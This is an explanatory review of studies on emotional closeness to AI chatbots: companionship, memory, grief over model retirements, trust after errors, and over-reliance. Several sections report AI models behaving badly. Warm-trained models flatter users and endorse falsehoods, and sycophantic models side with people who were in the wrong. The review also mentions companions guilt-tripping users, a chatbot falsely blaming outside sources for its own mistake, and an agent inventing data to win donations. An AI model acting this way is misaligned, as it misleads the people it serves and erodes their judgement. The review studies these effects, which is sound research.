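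The strength with the largest effects might also not be exactly 0.5, since the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28. If later models became slightly more relationship-seeking, they would have moved closer to 0.5, the strength that had the largest effects in the trial.

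### Memory made little difference

Participants easily noticed whether the agent had memory. When asked if it seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose agent had memory averaged 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. But memory did not make the agent more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it did not affect people's well-being. It raised ratings of how much the agent seemed like a friend by 3 points, about a fifth of the effect of a relationship-seeking manner, and ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points.

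Memory didn't increase closeness much in the DeepMind trial either. This may be because both trials used short conversations on topics the researchers had chosen or limited. Details from a chat about work may not help much in a chat about health the next day. Memory might matter more to someone who returns to the same problem for months, as Hanna does with her knee.

Even among participants whose agent had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the agent's manner created an illusion of personalisation. Friends often ask how someone is coping and respond warmly to the answer because they know the person well. An agent can do the same using only what the user typed in the last few minutes, and the user may assume it is drawing on earlier conversations.

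This makes it harder to interpret studies in which people link their closeness to an agent's memory, because some of them may be describing an attentive manner. It also means people can misjudge what an agent knows. Someone who feels an agent remembers her allergy might not mention it when she asks for a recipe.

### When AI seems conscious

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI assistants seem in interaction and, separately, whether AI is actually conscious. The second measure included questions about whether AI has emotions, is aware of its own existence, is hurt by insults and is pleased by thanks. Most people still did not believe that AI is conscious, but those who had talked to a relationship-seeking agent scored 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and 4.9 points higher on whether it is conscious.

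The questions were about AI assistants in general, so people were generalizing beyond the agent they had used. Someone can say that a film character seems frightened without believing that anyone is in danger, and much of what people report about chatbots may similarly describe how they seem rather than what people believe they are. Even so, a few weeks with a particular agent changed what people said they believed about AI, although they had learned nothing about how it works that would justify the change.

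Belief that AI is conscious also rose steadily with relationship-seeking, while liking and attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking level of 0.5. An agent can therefore be friendlier than people like and still make them more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

In the single-session study, relationship-seeking had no clear effect on this belief or on intentions to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such changes need repeated contact. However, participants in that study answered these questions roughly a month after their only session, while those in the four-week study answered on the day of their last conversation. A single conversation may have changed beliefs for a day or two. To find out whether repetition matters, researchers would have to question both groups equally long after their last conversation.

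People already saw relationship-seeking versions of the agent as more of a friend after the first week, when Kirk and colleagues first measured this, and the difference stayed about the same for the rest of the month. The agent's manner affected this rating much more than the number of weeks did.

### Other trials lasting several weeks

Three other trials used similar amounts of contact but compared different things. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) studied people who used chatbots for emotional support in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the companion app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

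| Trial | Length | People who finished | Groups | Measure closest to wanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,820 | Five levels of relationship-seeking | Sadness when conversations finish |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice | Distress without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 149 | Emotional use of a chatbot, or AI use as normal | Symptoms of dependence, such as withdrawal |
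| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 155 | Replika or word games | Whether people still used it four weeks later |

Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to discuss topics such as stress and relationships with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. The first group's attachment rose 33 percentage points more than the second's, and its ratings of the AI's empathy rose 26 points more. There was no clear difference in dependence.

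These figures sound larger than they are because they compare relative changes, not points on the scale. On a five-point scale, a one-point rise in attachment is a 100 per cent increase for someone who starts at 1 but a 25 per cent increase for someone who starts at 4. By the end, 40 per cent of those who used a chatbot for emotional support agreed that they felt attached to it, but the average answer was still on the "disagree" side of the scale. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some participants may have reported attachment because they thought it was expected. Also, the comparison group was rating AI in general, not one particular chatbot.

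People who had often used AI before the study became less attached during it than those who hadn't, but reported a larger increase in feelings of withdrawal. This fits the idea that wanting can grow without liking, but the researchers looked at many subgroups, so some differences will have arisen by chance.

### Voice, text and emotional dependence

Fang and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned the mode of conversation and the subject, which was personal, non-personal or up to the participant. Emotional dependence started low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

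Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used voice were slightly less dependent on it than those who typed, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. This may be surprising given how much speech made a language model seem human in the experiments by Cohn and colleagues. But voice users spent more time with ChatGPT, an average of 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and people who spent more time with it were also more dependent. If voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, a comparison at equal time leaves out that effect and makes voice look safer than it is.

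An automated analysis found empathy in 47 per cent of the text version's messages, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves, perhaps because others couldn't overhear them. The words may therefore have mattered more than the sound, which would fit the results from Kirk and colleagues, whose agents communicated in text. But empathetic wording can't be the whole explanation, because the engaging voice used more of it than the neutral voice and did not lead to more dependence.

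The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who discussed personal subjects were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. In the one by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics reported more reliance than those who debated policy. Much of the difference arises because the trials measured different things. Dependence in the first trial meant needing the chatbot and being upset without it, while reliance in the second meant acting on its advice. Dependence is closer to sadness at parting, which Kirk and colleagues do not list among the ratings that emotional topics raised. The people who chose their own subjects in the first trial may also have discussed personal matters.

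Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted ChatGPT more at the end of the study were more emotionally dependent on it, as were those who saw it as a friend. They measured trust and dependence at the same time, so either could have led to the other. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less by the end, after the analysis accounted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more.

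The results include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded those who missed several days in a row, wrote very little or skipped surveys. People who got bored with ChatGPT are therefore largely missing, and the groups may have become less similar than random assignment made them. Attrition was a much smaller problem in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

### Loneliness and the wish for company

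Guingrich and Graziano tested the three-factor theory's prediction that lonely people see more of a mind in a program. They asked 183 people how lonely they were and how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. They then randomly assigned each person to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks.

People who wanted company more tended to find Replika more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). Wanting company did not predict how human-like the word games seemed. These results support a narrower version of the theory, in which people see a mind in a program when they are looking for company. Chronically lonely people aren't always looking for it, since some have come to distrust others or given up trying.

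People who found Replika more human-like also said it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better. But they did not score differently on a questionnaire about the quality of their social lives. Perhaps the effects were too small for the questionnaire to detect, or people who were fond of Replika credited it with changes it hadn't caused. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is a randomised trial of whether months of AI use change how people see and treat each other. It is scheduled to run until the end of December 2026.

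On average, neither Guingrich and Graziano nor Kirk and colleagues found that a friendlier or more companionable program made people less lonely. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, Replika users were no less lonely than people who played word games. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking agents slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional and social health were about the same with friendly and formal versions. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy, but no worse than people who had talked to the model only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have been less beneficial than the debates, rather than harmful.

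Loneliness fell slightly in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but people also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, and a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than students who didn't. In another study it describes, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human partners had met briefly beforehand. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The results probably depend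 on what people would otherwise have done with the time, since a companion may be better than being alone but worse than talking to a friend.

### Do people go back?

If weeks of contact make people want an agent, they should keep using it when nobody is paying them to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had used a relationship-seeking agent said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but the difference was only about 6 points out of 100, and people may not act on their stated intentions.

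Four weeks after their study ended, Guingrich and Graziano contacted the participants again, and 65 from each group replied. Of those assigned word games, 62 per cent had kept playing after the study, while 22 per cent of those assigned Replika had kept talking to it. This counts against the idea that companions are unusually habit-forming for most people, though Wordle is a demanding comparison because it offers a new puzzle every day and millions of people already play it out of habit.

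The result doesn't rule out that a few people are strongly drawn to a companion, since most of these participants may never have wanted one. Of the 65 people in the Replika group who replied, 14 had used it again after the study, and 6 were still using it.

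## What happens when a familiar agent errs, changes or disappears?

Suppose Hanna's chatbot recommends a stretch that makes her knee worse. After months of useful advice and kind words, she might forgive the mistake as she would forgive a friend's. She might instead feel betrayed, which she would hardly feel if a website had given her the same advice. Closeness could therefore reduce or increase the damage a mistake does to trust, depending on which reaction is more common.

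The two predictions are about how far trust falls:

loss of trust = trust before the error − trust after it

After an agent errs, people who feel close to it should lose less trust than others if closeness makes them more forgiving, but more if they feel betrayed. Suppose Hanna feels close to a chatbot, and an error lowers her trust from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale, while a newcomer's trust drops from 4 to 3.5. Hanna still trusts the chatbot more, but she has lost twice as much trust. Researchers who measured trust only after the error would see her higher score and wrongly conclude that she was more forgiving.

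People who know a chatbot well can seem to forgive its mistakes when they have simply seen it give more right answers. If Hanna has seen a chatbot give 99 right answers, its first mistake lowers its record from 100 to 99 per cent. For someone who has seen four right answers, the same mistake lowers it to 80 per cent. Hanna has good reason to lose less trust, however she feels about the chatbot.

### Human-like agents and worsening advice

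*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) provided early evidence that people lose less trust in an agent whose advice gets worse if the agent is more human-like. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Uncertainty strengthened the effect of human-likeness. When the agents also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

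The advice was getting worse, so when people kept trusting it, their trust matched its quality less and less. The finding may also be unreliable. When other researchers repeated the design with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of foreign words with help from four agents, they found little evidence that trust in any agent was resilient. The 2016 experiments varied how human an agent seemed, not how close people felt to it.

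### A chatbot that corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a chatbot that asked about their day and said its favourite food was Italian. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a webpage, another discussed it with an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third discussed it with Drew. The scores below are on seven-point scales.

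| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Liking for Drew | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 6.25 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 6.07 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 6.18 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when the correction came from another source. They liked Drew about the same in every group.

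Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. But they asked about trust only at the end, and Drew made a mistake in every group, so trust may have fallen in all three groups and fallen least in the self-correction group. People in that group also had an extra discussion in which Drew presented evidence and asked for their reasoning, which could have made it seem more expert. The analyses cover 102 of the 120 people.

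Participants' comments include both predicted reactions. One person who heard the correction from Drew said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew." Another, who heard it from Dr. Kerry, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Sen and Lee infer that people lose more trust in an agent after an error when it has built a stronger bond with them, but their evidence for this is a few such comments.

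The statistics on closeness concern belief, not trust. When Drew corrected itself, people who had disclosed more to it tended to change their minds more (a correlation of 0.38), while in the other groups the two were barely related. This could mean that people listen more carefully to an agent they have confided in, though these participants had known Drew for only about 15 minutes. They also rated their disclosure after the correction, so those Drew had just persuaded may have remembered the conversation as more open.

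### Apologies and promises

Drew showed that it could find and fix its mistake, whereas many agents only apologise. *Who's Sorry Now* studied which apology people preferred after a chatbot failed a character called Alice. They generally preferred one that explained what had gone wrong to a rote or empathic one, but they disagreed about which was best for a hallucination, where a model makes something up. Every version contained an apology, so the study can't show whether people would have been as happy with a corrected answer and no apology.

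Research on repeated failures comes mainly from studies of robots. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews some of it, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures add up. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than it does after simpler attempts at repair, and denying the mistake can be worse than saying nothing. The timing of a repair may matter too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study of a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust after its mistake instead of during the emergency.

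A language model can make a promise it has no means of keeping. If Hanna's chatbot says it will never recommend that stretch again, keeping that promise may depend on a memory feature that she could switch off. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied apologies between agents built on language models, with no people involved. Agents that used cooperative language did not reliably behave better afterwards, and the results depended strongly on the model. Users therefore have little reason to treat a chatbot's apology as evidence that it will do better. A demonstration is more informative, and Sen and Lee cite a robot experiment in which showing that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level.

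### Mistakes and apparent bad faith

Recommending the wrong stretch is a failure of competence. If Hanna learned that the chatbot had recommended it because a company that sells stretching bands had paid for the mention, she would see a breach of goodwill. A user would see the same kind of breach in a companion that tries to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye.

Apparent breaches of goodwill are probably harder to repair. An agent that has made a mistake can show it has improved by getting the next answers right, but one that seems to have manipulated someone can't prove much by being kind, because a manipulative agent would be kind too. The robot experiments fit this reasoning. *When Robots Say No* cites work in which an apology helped when people put the failure down to a lack of competence. In another study it describes, explanations worked best when the robot blamed outside factors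 and worst when it admitted a problem of integrity. But these studies used robots, and none of the chatbot experiments above compared the two kinds of failure directly.

A chatbot may also regain a user's trust by falsely blaming outside factors for its mistakes. If Hanna's chatbot blames an outdated medical website for its own error, she may trust it again when she shouldn't.

Users form their own view of what kind of failure they have seen. Drew's claim about spinach was a factual error, yet one participant took it for a lie. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that observers attributed more agency to a robot, and held it somewhat more responsible, when it seemed to fail from lack of effort rather than lack of ability. A chatbot that forgets Hanna's knee may therefore annoy her more if she believes it could have remembered. Someone close to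 an agent may explain its mistakes more kindly, but may also see more intent behind them.

### Replika in 2023

An agent can also fail its users by changing. In early February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, and users who tried it got replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) interviewed Travis Butterworth, a Denver leatherworker who had listed himself and his companion, Lily Rose, as married in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" and said it broke his heart that "she knows it". Another user said that "the person I knew is gone".

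Some accounts link the change to an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. In its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, the Garante ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to children and the lack of any age check. The order covered only Italy, but the change affected users elsewhere. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters that the change was unrelated to the order.

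Butterworth's Replika companion, Lily Rose, still answered to the same name, but he missed the way she used to behave. According to Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Kuyda later summed up users' complaints in much the same way, saying that the companion's personality had gone and the relationship with it. Inquirer Technology's copy of the story (2023) says that on Friday 24 March she announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Butterworth did so at three in the morning and found it "wonderful to have her back", but then began to worry that the developers would neglect the old version.

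### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for most users until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-4o and several other models would be retired at the launch, and existing chats would open in GPT-5. A user could therefore return to an old conversation and find a different model answering. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

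The next day, Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August, OpenAI had restored it for all paying users (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates demand among the users who could.

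*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some posts did both, and most fitted none of the study's categories. One person had used GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business", and others had spent a long time learning to get the results they wanted from it. Many also resented having no say, and one complained about losing the right "to pick who I talk to". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

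Users also wrote that GPT-5 was "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that nobody had measured whether it was, and answers that empathy had not changed. People may have been reacting to a change in style, or just to an unfamiliar model. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that ChatGPT users were mourning that model, a successor to GPT-5, in November 2026. These may be different people, but the repetition suggests that users can miss whichever model they are used to, not only an unusually warm one.

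People who felt betrayed did not always lose trust in the agent. One post in Lai's collection asked people not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Someone who thinks this way can forgive every model but trust the company less, a possibility that neither of the two predictions about closeness allows for.

### When a companion is deleted

On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on human-like companion services took effect, at least two large Chinese platforms removed the companions that users had created. Jiang (姜, 2026) spoke to more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (roughly, "My AI lover vanished this summer"). Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, asked her companion that evening what they should eat, and he asked for her beef stew. When she told him to wait for her to get home, the app showed a message that the agent no longer existed.

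Some users tried to save their companions by copying years of chats into other software. Others refused because they felt the result would be somebody else. Lai describes the same division in a study by Banks of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. People who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved as if for a death. Users who refused a copy treated the companion as irreplaceable, as attachment in the strict sense would predict.

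How a relationship ends may also affect how people cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities and found that people who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. People who chose to leave may already have cared less, so giving others that choice might not comfort them as much. Grief was also more intense among people who saw their companion as more human.

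### How common is the grief?

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas and his colleagues looked for signs of loss in 54,861 Reddit posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities. They compared posts from the 30 days before each update with posts from the 30 days after.

| Community | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mentioned mental health |
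|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

The last column covers only posts that expressed the loss of an attachment. It counts words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", so it doesn't show how many people were ill.

Replika's community reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's, which fits the idea that changes hurt more in closer relationships. But the difference might also come from how long users had to wait, or from what each update removed. Replika users couldn't get their old companions back until late March, after the 30 days had ended, while paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4o back within a week and could use it for most of the period.

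These percentages are shares of posts, so one upset person could be counted many times. People who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react less strongly than people who post on Reddit, and says the Reddit posters may differ in other ways, such as having fewer friends offline.

### Does closeness itself make the difference?

Surveys of long-standing users miss the people who quit, and so did the Replika interviews. If users who can't forgive a companion's bad mistake leave, those who remain will seem very forgiving, even if closeness didn't make them that way. Studies of grief have the opposite problem, because their participants are mostly the people a change hurt most.

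None of the studies above randomly varied something likely to make people closer to an agent and then had the agent fail. De Visser and colleagues varied how human the agent seemed, Sen and Lee gave everyone the same friendly small talk, and companies imposed the updates on all their users at once. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest, since it randomly assigned how much an agent encouraged a bond and lost few participants. However, it ended with a planned goodbye, and people can be sad to part from an agent without having lost any trust in it. If the agent had given everyone the same bad advice in the third week, the researchers could have seen whether people forgave it more quickly when it had encouraged a bond more.

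## Does closeness lead people to rely on agents too much?

People can only forgive or resent mistakes they notice. If Hanna's chatbot kindly but wrongly tells her that her knee can handle a half-marathon, she may run it. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

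How often someone follows an agent's advice doesn't show whether she over-relies on it. Suppose two runners each get 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and each follows 90. If one rejects the 10 wrong pieces and the other rejects 10 good ones, only the second over-relies. Researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them.

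People can also over-rely on an agent that has earned their trust. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw an assistant answer four questions in a row correctly. It then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question with 24 of them, and persuaded 96 per cent. Closeness is unlikely to explain this, since the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61 per cent of the time on the fifth question, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Persuasion was easier because the researchers had chosen a question that each person felt unsure about. Even so, over-reliance can be high without any bond, so a study of closeness has to show that closeness increases it.

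### How closeness might lead to worse decisions

The worry that closeness makes people rely on agents too much depends on several claims. People feel closer to warm agents, which make more mistakes, partly because they agree with users too readily. People also trust agreeable agents more, so they follow more wrong advice.

There is good evidence that warmth increases closeness. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, people felt closer to a warmer chatbot, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking manner made an agent seem more like a friend. The later claims need more evidence.

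The figures in this table are invented to show how the claims would combine. In them, users follow right and wrong advice equally often, roughly as people did in the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues.

| Invented agent, per 100 pieces of advice | Wrong advice given | Share of advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 80% | 8 | 72 |
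| Followed more, equally accurate | 10 | 90% | 9 | 81 |
| Less accurate, followed equally often | 25 | 80% | 20 | 60 |
| Less accurate and followed more | 25 | 90% | 22.5 | 67.5 |

With the plain agent, users follow wrong advice in 8 per cent of cases (0.10 × 0.80). If a warm agent is wrong 25 per cent of the time instead of 10, and users follow 90 per cent of its advice instead of 80, the figure rises to 22.5 per cent (0.25 × 0.90). The higher error rate alone would add 12 cases per 100, while the higher rate of following advice alone would add only one. With these figures, the danger depends mainly on whether warmth makes agents less accurate.

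### Do warm models make more mistakes?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five language models (trained them further on new examples) to sound warmer. To make the examples, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

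They report that the warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors than the originals. However, the average increase on questions with nothing added was only 7.4 points, with increases of 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tasks.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* gives an example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question intriguing, said many people believe he escaped, and added that declassified American documents supported the idea.

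The researchers also gave some questions an extra sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

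When a message expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened by 60 per cent. Expressing closeness to the model did not clearly change the gap. If this holds for real users, Hanna's fondness for her chatbot would not in itself make its answers worse, but telling it how miserable she is about her knee might.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that models learn the habit from human writing, in which people who are being warm often soften or avoid contradicting others. Their control experiments suggest that warmth was responsible. When they trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone did not explain the mistakes. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest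 did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in errors.

The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The five models date from 2024, and companies may use training methods that reward accuracy as well as warmth. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The questions also had clear answers, unlike many that people ask a companion when seeking personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a feeling, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

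The 15-point rise in the invented example is about twice the average they found for plain questions, and somewhat more than they found for sad users. If the rise were 7.4 points and users followed 90 per cent of the advice, users would follow wrong advice in about 16 cases per 100, still twice as many as with the plain agent.

### Do people trust an agent that takes their side?

A warm agent may also tell users that they behaved well when they didn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models' responses with people's judgements. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The comparison included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be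 in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a model about a conflict from their own lives. This table shows how approval changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval.

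| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75 per cent after disapproval. Approval also raised trust in the model by 6 to 9 per cent when participants were told the replies came from an AI, and made people 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

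These experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read even neutral replies as approval. Trust may therefore have fallen when the model criticised people, rather than risen when it approved. We also cannot know who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more justified after talking to the model may have been right to feel that way.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) help supply the missing comparison by testing a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, both with and without special instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree even at the expense of the facts. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one version. In another, 198 people each got feedback from one version on emails they had written.

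People rated the accuracy-first version less trustworthy than the uninstructed one, and less respectful and satisfying than all the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version higher than the uninstructed one, possibly because the uninstructed model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test. Sun and Wang also found that adopting users' opinions can backfire when a chatbot is already complimentary.

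These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6 per cent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. People had found no clear difference in trustworthiness between the uninstructed and most sycophantic versions, but they had discussed opinions and emails, so they had little chance to see the model abandon a correct answer. Naveed and Fain also found no clear difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were.

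### Does more trust mean following more wrong advice?

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but the reply swayed their judgement by about the same amount either way. Writing the reply in a warm, human-like style did not clearly change how much it swayed them either.

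This weakens the claim that people follow wrong advice because they feel close to an agent and trust it. Approval could have influenced readers more directly, by giving them a conclusion they were glad to accept. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so readers had less reason to reconsider. If approval works this way, Hanna could believe a stranger who told her she was right to snap at her running partner, even if she didn't feel close to the stranger.

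The trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to testing the last step on its own, because only the chatbot's manner varied. People agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they did not get clearly fewer questions right. Both can be true because each question had four options, so people could switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer without lowering their score.

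Participants also had little time to bond with the chatbot, and someone who has confided in an agent for a year may respond differently.

### Closeness and reliance in the same people

A direct test would randomly vary how close people feel to an agent, then count how often they follow its right and wrong advice. There seems to be no such study, so the evidence has to come from separate studies of parts of the question. Those studies don't quite match, because Ibrahim and colleagues changed models' warmth but didn't test users' decisions, and Cheng and colleagues mainly changed whether a model took the user's side. Multiplying their results, as the example with made-up figures does, would treat different kinds of warmth and different kinds of advice as the same thing.

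The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues measured both closeness and over-reliance in the same people. The final task asked participants for new uses for a household object, and they believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Accepting one of the model's impossible suggestions was therefore over-reliance in the strict sense.

Personalisation didn't increase closeness or the acceptance of impossible suggestions, so comparing the groups can't show what closeness does. People also did the task only once, so it can't show whether they became less careful over the five days. Closeness, perceived competence and people's stated willingness to take the model's advice all rose during the trial. People may have become more willing to take advice because they felt closer to the model, because they thought it more competent, or just because they were used to it.

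In their charity experiment, Genç and colleagues studied how closeness relates to a decision about money. They had 360 people talk for three minutes to an agent called Alex, which asked them to donate to a wildlife charity. The researchers had invented the charity and told Alex to make up realistic data and stories. They also gave Alex one of eight personalities, each combining one trait from each of three pairs: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

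Alex's personality had no statistically significant effect on donations overall. Donations were more closely related to how people felt about Alex. Each step closer on the overlapping-circles scale was associated with about €1 more in donations, and closeness explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people gave. Each extra point of trust or perceived competence was also associated with nearly €1 more. Perceived benevolence had no clear link with donations once the analysis controlled for trust and competence.

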